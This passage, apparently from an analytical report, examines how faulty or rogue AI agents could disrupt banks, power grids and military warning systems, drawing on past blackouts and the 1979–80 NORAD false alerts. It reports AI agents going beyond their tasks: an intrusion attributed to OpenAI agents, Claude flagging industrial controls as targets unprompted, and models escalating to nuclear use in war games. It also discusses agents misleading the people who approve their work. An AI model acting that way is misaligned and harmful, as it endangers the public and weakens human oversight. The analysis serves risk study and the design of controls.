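The Record compares the letter with a worst-case scenario in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could then take years, and doubts about balances could set off withdrawals that threaten the whole financial system. The scenario is meant for planning and isn't a prediction.

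A bank can't ask customers to wait even a fortnight, but it could pay them something before it knows exactly what they are owed. Suppose the example bank has 5 million customers and a protected, month-old list of their names and rough balances. It could let each of them withdraw up to $2,000 straight away. Withdrawals would total at most $10 billion, half of the bank's available cash, and it would lose little on the few customers whose real balance turned out to be lower than what they withdrew. The list would have to be stored where neither the agent nor an intruder could change it, and staff would need a way to make the payments without the systems they were rebuilding.

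## Power grids: from a faulty agent to a blackout

Unlike a bank, which can hold a payment until the next morning, a power grid can delay almost nothing, because power stations generate most electricity at the moment somebody uses it. A grid can therefore collapse in seconds. But engineers have always had to plan for sudden failures, and many of a grid's defences work without control room staff or AI agents.

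### What keeps a grid standing

Generators on the same grid turn in step, at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When people use more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse.

The first defence is inertia. Heavy spinning machines take time to slow down, which gives the other defences a few seconds to respond. The second is reserves, which are power stations and batteries that can quickly supply more power. Grid operators size these for the largest single loss they expect. Continental Europe keeps about 3 GW of its fastest reserve, enough to cover two large nuclear reactors stopping together, and all of it has to be running within 30 seconds.

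If the reserves aren't enough, relays in substations cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. This is called load shedding, and in continental Europe it starts when the frequency falls to 49 Hz. Other relays disconnect a line or transformer that is carrying too much current. All these relays act automatically on local measurements. As a last resort, staff can drive to a substation and operate the equipment by hand.

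Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally. A power station 500 km away can help with a shortage of power but can do little about a voltage problem.

### Where an agent could do harm

Most of the AI that electricity companies describe publicly is for analysis. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers forecasting and real-time recommendations for control-room staff. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, from the software vendor OATI, describes agents that review the day's outages each night, answer questions about procedures and warn of new reliability problems. None of these uses requires authority to switch equipment.

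An agent in the office might handle bills, repair tickets and maintenance plans. Most of its mistakes would take days to matter. If it scheduled two important lines for repair in the same week, planners and control-room staff would have several chances to notice.

But some office systems have physical effects. Most modern American electricity meters contain a switch that the utility can open remotely, for example when a customer moves out or doesn't pay. A utility could easily let an agent that chases unpaid bills operate these switches. If the agent wrongly disconnected 100,000 homes using 1 kW each, the households would lose power, but the 100 MW drop in demand would barely affect a large grid. Hammer, a blogger who works from official records, reports that nobody has documented a malicious mass disconnection.

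A failure in office systems can also stop a service because the operator shuts it down as a precaution. Hammer gives two pipeline examples. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline closed its fuel pipeline after an attack on its business systems. In February 2020 ransomware at a gas company spread from the office systems and disabled the screens that showed staff the pipeline's condition. The controllers still worked, but the company closed the pipeline for about two days because staff could no longer monitor it.

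An agent that forecasts demand, or decides which power stations should run, could leave too few of them ready. If it underestimated the next day's demand by 2 GW, staff would probably notice the shortfall during the morning and call on other stations, at some expense. They would be less likely to notice it if the agent also supplied the figures they used to check the forecast.

An agent allowed to control breakers or generators could cut off a town or a power station within a second. This case matters most for a blackout, and the rest of the example is based on it.

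### One gigawatt or five

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an isolated grid has 40 GW of generation running and 3 GW of reserves. Five companies each control 1 GW of power stations through an AI agent. One agent misreads a maintenance notice and shuts its stations down. The frequency starts to fall at a rate of

f × P ÷ (2 × H × S)

where f is the normal frequency, P is the lost power, H is the grid's inertia in seconds and S is the capacity of the generators running. With f at 50 Hz, P at 1 GW, H at 4 seconds and S at 40 GW, the rate is about 0.16 Hz per second. If the reserves arrive evenly over 30 seconds, they replace the missing gigawatt after ten. The frequency bottoms out at about 49.2 Hz and no customer loses power.

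Now suppose a faulty update causes all five agents to make the same mistake at once. The grid loses 5 GW, the frequency falls five times as fast, and it passes 49 Hz after about 1.3 seconds, when the reserves have hardly started. Relays cut off 5% of demand, then more as the frequency keeps falling. Perhaps a tenth of customers lose power. The rest of the grid keeps running if the relays work and no other power stations disconnect, but if others do, the whole grid may go down.

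The five agents are no more skilled than the one, and they need not make mistakes any more often. Suppose each wrongly shuts down on one day in 1,000. Between them, the five average one shutdown every 200 days whether or not their faults are connected. What correlation changes is how often the shutdowns coincide, and it takes four at once to exceed the reserves:

| Share of each agent's failures that come from a fault common to all five | How often four or more fail on the same day |
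|---|---|
| None | Once in over 500 million years |
| 1% | About once in 270 years |
| All | About once in three years |

Halving every agent's error rate would only change the 270 years to about 550. If two of the five companies moved to a model without the same flaw, a shared fault could remove at most 3 GW, which the reserves cover. A grid operator could also treat all the power stations under one model as a single large station and hold 5 GW of reserves. That would cost money every day, and the operator would first have to know which companies used the model.

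Something similar has already happened on the demand side. In July 2024 a fault on a line in Virginia led data centres to switch to their own backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. Each data centre was protecting its own computers in much the same way, and none had malfunctioned or gone rogue, but the grid had to absorb the combined drop. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that the head of NERC, which writes America's grid reliability standards, cited events in Virginia and Texas in which large data centres amplified instability. In July 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for such loads by the end of the year.

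### What has caused real blackouts

| Event | Cyberattack? | Main cause | People affected | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | No | Lines touching trees, hidden by a software fault | About 50 million | Up to four days in parts of the US |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Yes | Attackers opened breakers remotely | About 230,000 customers | Up to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Yes | Attackers disabled a substation | Part of Kyiv | About an hour |
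| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | No | Rising voltage and generators disconnecting | Over 50 million | About 16 to 18 hours |
| Poland, December 2025 | Yes | Attackers damaged control equipment | No widespread loss of power or heat | Not applicable |

The 2003 blackout is probably the best guide to what a faulty agent could do. On 14 August, a software fault silently stopped the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Over the next two hours, several of FirstEnergy's power lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Neighbouring operators phoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's staff were slow to believe them because their own system showed nothing wrong. The failure then spread across eight states and Ontario within minutes. Parts of Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week.

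An agent that sorts alarms could cause the same problem by leaving out an important one. In their guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may miss safety information when the AI misses it. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against something independent, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. FirstEnergy's staff had an independent source in the phone calls, so such a check only helps if people will believe it over the screen.

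After the 2015 attack, Ukrainian staff restored power largely by going to substations and closing breakers by hand. Hammer calls the 2015 and 2016 attacks the only confirmed cases of a cyberattack cutting power. He leaves out an October 2022 attack in which, according to the security firm Mandiant, Russian hackers tripped breakers at a Ukrainian substation during missile strikes. Even counting that attack, there are few confirmed cases, and none in the United States.

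The two accidents in the table each affected over 200 times as many people as the largest attack. This suggests that a blackout depends much more on the grid already being under strain, or on a fault in many places at once, than on a clever adversary. But there have been too few attacks to conclude that they are harmless.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 began with smaller losses than the 3 GW in the example. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, Spain lost 355 MW of generation near Granada at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 MW in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 MW across several provinces, bringing the total to 2,010 MW. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

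The problem was high voltage. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. As generators disconnected, the grid absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. Load shedding started automatically in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse, because it is designed to correct a shortage of power, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage further.

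So a grid's reserves are only part of its safety margin, and a set of faulty agents might bring it down without removing 3 GW. The Spanish generators also behaved alike without sharing any agent. Many had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause and did not list a cyberattack among the causes. The Spanish government's inquiry found no sign of one.

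The blackout also supports the case for more automation. Spain had equipment called shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but only about 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff switched the reactors manually and had no time to connect the rest, whereas an automated system could have connected them faster.

Grid operators can automate voltage control without an AI agent. A simple controller can connect a reactor whenever the voltage passes a set level, and engineers can test every state the controller can be in. CISA and its partners tell operators to consider whether an established technology meets their needs before turning to AI.

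To restart a grid after a total blackout, operators need power stations that can start without outside electricity. They build small, separate grids around these stations, add customers a few at a time to keep supply and demand balanced, and then join the grids together. After the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator had power in all its substations by 4 a.m. and had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. (Red Eléctrica, 2025). heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that experts considered this remarkably quick for such a large failure. However, Spanish engineers knew that their equipment was sound and their readings were accurate. If a faulty agent with switching authority caused a blackout, operators would first have to make sure it couldn't open the same breakers again.

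### The attack on Poland

A cyberattack can damage equipment at many power sites without causing a blackout, as happened in Poland. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms. The grid company could no longer control the sites remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team. The attackers also tried to destroy data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them.

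In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also shut down a steam turbine at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. Staff responded quickly, and no one lost heating. It took more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. They succeeded partly because of a faulty configuration that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland and believes is common elsewhere.

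The sites' independence protected the public. Wind turbines don't need constant instructions, so they kept running when they lost contact with the control room. If an AI agent had been continuously adjusting each farm's output, and the farms had no safe setting to fall back on, losing contact could have cut the power too. But the sites also shared a configuration, which could give one attacker or misbehaving agent the same way into many of them.

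### How good AI is at attacking plants

Sabin (2026) reported in Axios's *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that researchers at Frenos, a company that sells security to industrial operators, had tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. The study included 16,980 tests: 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. Three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

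These figures are less alarming than they sound, because Frenos gave the models information about the targets and no model touched a live system. The models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and either mistake could ruin a real attack. Frenos says the study doesn't show that AI can find targets and carry out attacks without human direction. But Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and more capable tools might have improved the results.

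The differences between models are hard to interpret. Three models that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, while the best foreign downloadable model succeeded in 36.2% and the best American downloadable model in 5.2%. A low score could mean that a model can't plan an attack or that it refuses to, and outsiders can't tell which because Frenos didn't name the models.

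In a real attack in January 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. They found a monitoring interface but failed to reach the operational controls. Claw Times (2026) cites a report by Dragos, an industrial security company, which found that Claude had identified the control systems as a valuable target without anyone asking it to look for them. Claude was working for the attackers, so it was not a rogue agent. But a utility's own agent may also find equipment that nobody mentioned while looking for ways to finish a job.

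The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In results published in March 2026, the best models completed fewer than two steps on average, and no run completed more than three. Newer models are better at hacking in general, so these results are probably out of date.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a lack of industrial knowledge still holds attackers back, because they can get into a plant's network without knowing what its valves and breakers do. The security firm Kaspersky expects this protection to weaken because industrial companies now ask public AI models about their engineering problems. Whether attackers can benefit depends on what the model developers do with those questions. Some attackers are already reaching equipment. US agencies have tracked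 a group, believed to be linked to Iran, that has targeted controllers at American water and energy sites since at least March 2026.

All of this evidence is about attackers. A utility's own agent may start with a login and the plant's manuals, both of which an outsider must work to get. Poor results in hacking tests therefore offer little reassurance about that agent, and the risk it poses depends on which equipment its permissions cover.

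### May an agent operate a breaker?

CISA and its partners don't forbid using AI to control a plant, but they want a person in the loop, partly because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them." If an AI system changes the logic that runs a plant, they want safety limits, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person has to step in. They also want operators to decide in advance how badly an AI system must perform before the plant returns to ordinary automation.

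They also warn that AI could make a cascading failure more likely by linking actions more tightly. This fits the example of the five companies, in which the agents went from a misread notice to a shutdown too quickly for anyone to intervene. But the guidance is voluntary and addresses each operator separately.

America's mandatory security standards for the grid mostly predate generative AI and don't address it, according to an opinion piece on Energy Central, a site for the power industry. NERC does require the main grid operators to staff their real-time control desks with certified people. That rule also predates AI agents, and it doesn't specify how much those people may delegate to software.

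Two newer measures help indirectly. New York's utility regulator has ordered companies to file a complete inventory of how they use AI and the procedures that govern it, Utility Dive reports. If the companies also list their suppliers, the regulator could work out how much of the state's equipment depends on one model. FERC has also approved stronger basic security rules for systems that matter little individually, because a coordinated attack on many of them could disrupt the grid, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. The same reasoning applies well to shared agents, but the rules call for better password protection and intruder detection, which are aimed at outsiders.

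Utilities will probably be increasingly tempted to delegate decisions to AI. An official at Argonne National Laboratory said that a new AI model of the grid ran calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can (MeriTalk, 2026). At that speed, an hour's calculation takes under a second, and the person who has to approve the result becomes the slowest part of the process. Utilities could keep most of the benefit by letting AI propose any switching action and having fixed software reject those that would leave the grid unable to survive its next large loss.

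### How long people can manage without power

A grid has some advantages over a bank in recovering from a faulty agent. Its relays act locally, so an agent without access to them can't stop them from protecting the equipment. Engineers can also check what the computers show against physical readings, such as whether a line is live, whereas a bank balance exists only as a record. A utility can often restore supply to one district while it is still investigating another.

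Water systems have similar limits. When attackers broke into a water controller near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, staff took it offline and ran the pumping station by hand. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, an attack made a storage tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer finds no case in which a cyberattack delivered contaminated water to an American tap.

Recovery can take much longer if equipment is damaged. Staff can close a breaker in minutes, but a large transformer is usually built to order and can take two years or more to replace. Protective relays normally disconnect a transformer before it fails, so an agent would have to bypass them to destroy it. Damage to controllers, as happened in Poland, is more likely, but controllers are smaller and easier to replace if there are spares. POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), contributed by the equipment maker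 Siemens Energy, claims that utilities need months to recover from an attack. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in that claim. The Ukrainian outages ended within hours, though restoring supply is only the first part of a recovery.

In a blackout, other services fail at different times. Trains and traffic lights stop at once. Mobile phone masts often have batteries for a few hours, and hospitals have generators that run as long as somebody can deliver fuel. Water pressure falls when the supply tanks run empty. A three-hour blackout is mostly a nuisance, except for people stuck in lifts or dependent on medical equipment at home. After sixteen hours, as in parts of Spain and Portugal, many of the batteries are flat, and engineers may struggle to phone the colleagues they need to restart the grid. After three days, the shortage of fuel and clean water could become more dangerous than the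 loss of electricity.

The length of a blackout can depend on how many sites need attention at once. Suppose an agent leaves the controllers at 200 substations unusable. The company can still operate the substations by hand, but if each needs one person around the clock in eight-hour shifts, that takes 600 people a day. If engineers can repair the controllers at ten substations a day, the repairs take 20 days. If only three substations were affected, the company would need nine people and would finish the repairs the same day.

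Few utilities employ 600 people who can operate a substation by hand, and CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI erodes those skills. Restarting a dead grid also takes practice. Digital Substation, an engineering site, reports that the Iberian investigation called for compulsory tests, at least every three years, of whether power stations can start without outside power. A utility that wants to give agents switching authority could test its staff in a similar way by turning off the agents at every site on the same day and counting how many sites it can keep running.

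## Military networks: from a faulty agent to a wrong decision

The public depends on military commanders to know what is happening, and on armed forces to carry out those commanders' orders and do nothing else. A faulty agent that showed one false report to a general deciding whether to fire, or lost a true one, might do more harm than an agent that stopped a defence ministry's email for a week. An engineer can test whether a power line is live, but a commander usually can't check a report in person, and an enemy may be trying to mislead him.

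More people also have to keep trusting the system. Allies share secrets with an armed force and base their own plans on its promises. Adversaries have to believe that a country controls its missiles, because an adversary that doubts this may be quicker to put its own missiles on alert.

### Which agents, on which networks

Military networks fall roughly into three groups: administration and logistics, intelligence and planning, and warning and command. Governments disclose the most about agents in the first group, less in the second, and the least in the third.

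Most of the known agents do administrative work. The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, opened an AI platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the department has made its use mandatory. By July 2026 the platform had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Yet in May the department had claimed "hundreds of thousands" of agents, according to bzh.life's *Пентагон уклав угоди з техгігантами, щоб інтегрувати ШІ у засекречені військові мережі*. The difference may be because users abandoned agents they had built, or because the department changed how it counts them. Many are probably chat assistants with saved instructions, and neither figure measures how many can act without approval.

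In August the department added ChatGPT to the tools it allows for unclassified work, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). During the war with Iran, technical experts built prototypes of dozens of AI apps alongside staff at Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

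Some administrative uses matter more than they sound. Edwards also mentions a pilot in which agents help approve new software for the department's networks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes another pilot, which uses AI to manage document classification. If the AI marked an accurate report as too secret to share, an ally could miss a warning.

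In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use AI for intelligence and planning on classified networks (Impact Levels 6 and 7). The stated purposes are to combine data, improve situational understanding and support decisions (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Officials did not explain in detail how they would use the tools, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Anthropic is not among the eight. It had reportedly objected to the use of its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

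The best-known planning agents belong to Thunderforge, a project for which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI in March 2025. The agents help staff compare possible plans and build simulations. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an item on the military news site Breaking Defense, reports that the project covered both Pacific Command and European Command by October 2026. It also reports that planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster, with results at least as good, in independent tests by an unnamed research organisation. The same figure appears in a Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how often staff caught an agent's mistakes.

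Other tools are closer to the use of force. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one that would offer targets to a commander, who presumably still chooses among them.

There is almost no public evidence about the use of AI agents in missile warning and command. No government has publicly said that it lets an AI agent issue a missile warning or pass on a launch order. BAE Systems and Scale AI announced plans in March 2026 to put Scale AI's technology into combat vehicles and unspecified "deterrence programs" (ExecutiveBiz's *BAE Systems, Scale AI Collaborating on Agentic AI Defense*). Other armed forces publish less than the American military does. NATO bought an AI-supported command system from the American company Palantir in 2025, but didn't say in its announcement what the software may do without a person's approval.

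### Bad data in supplies and intelligence

An agent merging the fuel records of two allied armies could read 40,000 litres as 40,000 US gallons. The stock would then look almost four times as large as it is, and planners could send vehicles too far to return. This error is serious, but staff at the depot can measure the fuel, and they usually have days to do it.

Intelligence is harder to check because analysts rely on agreement between separate sources. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a column of vehicles is preparing to attack, and then receive a report of ammunition trucks. Such a report is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not, so the odds of an attack rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise the odds to 16:9, or 64%.

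But an agent may have written the second report by summarising the first. The staff then estimate 64% when their evidence supports only 31%. Intelligence services made this mistake long before AI, and careful labelling of sources helps to prevent it. Agents could make it more common, because they produce summaries quickly and other agents read them.

### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) have already sent false reports of a nuclear attack to American commanders. NORAD is based in Colorado and watches for incoming missiles. In 1979 it sent its warnings to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

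The main account of the 1980 alerts is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, adds exact timings.

| Date | What failed | What screens showed | Duration | Military response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data entered the live system | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Six to eight minutes until NORAD ruled out an attack | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
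| 28 May 1980 | A part in a communications computer | About 2,000 missiles | Six seconds | None |
| 3 June 1980 | The same part | Two missiles, then 200, then about 2,000 | 33 minutes until the alert ended | Bomber crews started their engines, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 6 June 1980 | The same part | About 2,000 missiles | 17 minutes until the alert ended | Bomber crews started their engines |

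The November figure is a range because the sources disagree. Brown reported at the time that officers had rejected the warning in less than six minutes, according to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). *November 9, 1979*, a short history page, gives eight minutes.

Brown also told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. But investigators never found out exactly what had happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote four months later that they could not reproduce the failure, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

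The 1980 alerts had a different cause. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending messages that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, so the officers responsible for judging the threat couldn't see the false numbers their computer was sending to the other posts.

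### What stopped the alerts

The warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and ground radars to detect the missile itself. In both years, these sensors showed no attack. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The numbers also made no sense, because they changed at random and differed from one command post to another. Hart and Goldwater found that every post had decided within minutes that the data were false.

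None of them knew why the data were false, but they only needed to establish that there was no attack, and they left the cause for later. This is encouraging, because commanders could reject a rogue agent's false report just as quickly if they had evidence that the agent couldn't have altered.

A badly placed agent would remove that protection. Suppose an agent reads the satellite and radar data and writes one summary for all the command posts. Any mistake in the summary would then reach every post, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The faulty chip produced nonsense, but a language model's mistakes tend to be plausible. It might falsely report a launch and then, a few minutes later, a radar track, in the order an officer would expect. Command posts could avoid this by keeping the raw sensor displays next to the summary and never letting an agent write to those displays.

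After 1980, NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings. Strategic Air Command told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data direct from the sensors before alerting crews. An armed force could apply all three changes to an agent without knowing how its model works.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war during the alerts, while GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right, since a crisis can begin without anybody preparing to fire.

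The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same fault could have ended worse during a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). One such test took place on 14 March 1980, less than three months before the June alerts, and one of the several missiles launched briefly seemed to threaten Alaska, Canada and Oregon. Officers settled the matter in five minutes, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. If the faulty chip had been reporting nonexistent missiles that night, satellite data would have confirmed that something had been launched.

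### An intrusion that looks like an act of state

An agent can also cause a military problem from outside military networks. Hugging Face, for example, announced the July 2026 intrusion into its systems before anyone knew that the agents behind it were OpenAI's.

Suppose such agents had instead entered a firm that supplies the Chinese navy, during a stand-off over Taiwan. Investigators would find a skilled and persistent intruder working from American servers. They might trace it to a company that has an agreement with the Pentagon, as OpenAI does, and they could reasonably suspect the US government. Washington could truthfully deny responsibility, but the denial would prove little because a guilty government would deny it too. The company's records might be convincing if it knew about the intrusion and agreed to share them. Once runaway agents are a familiar explanation, a government that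 had ordered an attack could also blame one.

Most intrusions of this kind would probably lead to protests, sanctions or retaliatory hacking. Governments have spied on each other's computers for decades without going to war over it. An intrusion into missile warning or nuclear command systems would be much more dangerous, because the victim might think it was preparation for a first strike.

### Deciding before the cause is known

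No investigation of an agent could finish in the time a president would have to respond to a missile warning. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take less. On 3 June 1980, the formal conference about the false warning ended 32 minutes after the warning first appeared, so in a real attack the missiles could have landed before the conference was over. In the 2026 incidents, it took between one day and several months to notice that an agent had misbehaved.

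This was already a concern in 1979, when William Odom, then on the White House staff, wrote a memo objecting to a plan to launch missiles on electronic warning of an attack. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" (National Security Archive, 2019).

AI companies usually present speed as a military advantage. *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post for Scale AI (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), compares it to making three chess moves for each one by the opponent. The post also describes people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which roughly means that they stop approving each step and instead supervise the process, stepping in when necessary. But faster planning doesn't have to mean faster action. If agents cut a ten-hour analysis by 36%, the staff gain 3.6 hours, which they could spend checking the agents' sources. The risk is that they use all of that time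 to act sooner, which is tempting if the enemy has agents too.

Researchers have used war games to study what language models do when they make the decisions themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models in simulations where one model ran all eight countries. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three later models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it had a deadline.

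These results are a good reason not to let a language model command nuclear forces, which no government is known to be considering. They are weaker evidence about an agent that drafts options for a person. The games have no real casualties, the wording of the instructions can change what a model does, and 21 games is a small sample. Human players also escalate in war games. A more useful experiment would give officers under time pressure an agent's advice containing one serious error, and count how many notice it.

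### Why the harm might stop early

Armed forces have stronger defences against a faulty agent than most companies do. They keep classified networks apart from the internet and from ordinary office systems, so an agent that misbehaves on the unclassified part of GenAI.mil should have no route to missile warning systems. This separation protects less well against an agent that they have installed on a classified network themselves, as the May agreements allow.

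People also keep authority over force. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pentagon policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. That gap matters more as weapons become more autonomous. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs describes a test by the start-up Scout AI in which linked agents found and blew up an empty truck after a person typed a command. Nobody intervened during the strike, but the company estimated that the system was at least a year from being ready for use.

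Requiring human approval protects best against an agent that would fire a weapon. It protects less against an agent that misinforms the person giving approval, who may then make a sensible decision based on false information. Independent sensors are the better defence in that case.

Experience with false signs also matters, and American officers had a lot of it. In the first half of 1980, their command posts held 2,228 conferences to evaluate sensor readings, about 12 a day, and only 69 concerned a possible threat to North America. But officers risk getting too used to false signs. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored".

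Not every country has had the same safeguards. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system meant to let a few officers in a bunker start a retaliatory strike even if an attack had killed the country's leaders.

An agent's mistake in a supply depot or planning office seems much more likely than a false missile warning, and people would usually have time to correct it. The worst case requires an agent in the warning chain, the loss of independent checks, and a crisis in which commanders already expect an attack.

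### Incidents the public never hears about

Outsiders can't tell how close any armed force is to that worst case. Governments don't publish which agents run on classified networks, what permissions they have or how often they fail. No agent is publicly known to have caused a failure in military command, but that is weak evidence that none has. If there had been five incidents on classified networks, each with a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that the public had heard of none of them. Some failures become public, such as the National Security Agency's network outage in November 2026, but others stay secret for a long time. The public didn't learn of the alert of 28 May 1980 until 2012.

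The public can't lose trust over an incident it doesn't know about, but the trust of officials and officers matters too. Brown wrote that the 1980 alerts had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and the officers who started their engines twice in one week had reason to feel the same. If officers stop believing an agent's reports, the armed force loses a source of information, even if no newspaper has mentioned the incident. The risk may be greater if they still believe the reports because their superiors kept an earlier failure secret.

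Secrecy can also make a false alert worse once news of it gets out. After the November 1979 alert, officials misled at least one reporter about how far up the warning had gone, according to the National Security Archive. *The New York Times* reported that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. That may have calmed American readers, but it alarmed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who complained to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Meanwhile, the State Department briefed NATO allies because it feared that Moscow would use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons.

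The following June, Brown told Carter that they should be "brutally honest internally" but fix the computers "with a minimum of publicity". That approach works only if nobody leaks the story and the other side's intelligence services miss it. A government could instead tell selected outsiders in confidence, including allies, legislators and sometimes the rival. Hart and Goldwater wrote classified and unclassified versions of their report, and legislators could ask for both versions after a serious failure by a military AI agent.

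## Whether the public loses trust when systems fail

Mastrogiacomo's argument depends on people losing trust in banks, power companies or governments after an agent misbehaves inside one of them. The United States had a partial test of this in November 2026, when email, air travel, the country's largest bank and a spy agency's network all failed within six days, and many Americans didn't believe the official explanations. The episode shows how people reacted when important systems failed and they suspected the worst, but not how they would react to a rogue agent, because nobody has found one behind any of the failures.

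### Trust in whom

A customer whose card stops working might lose trust in her bank, in electronic payments generally, or in the officials who tell her what happened. She can lose one kind of trust without losing the others. For example, she could move to another bank and keep paying by card, or think the government is lying and still pay the same way as before.

The best measure of trust in a firm is whether customers leave, because leaving takes effort. Trust in a kind of service, such as air travel or banking, can be measured by whether people fly again or start keeping more cash at home. Stockpiling shows that people expect shops or electricity to fail, whether or not they blame anybody. Surveys that ask people whether they believe the official account are the main way to measure trust in officials.

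Each measure can be misleading. Passengers can't choose another provider of air traffic control, so full planes don't prove that they trust the current one. People may stockpile because of a rumour or a storm, and they often tell pollsters they are worried without doing anything about it.

### Four failures in six days

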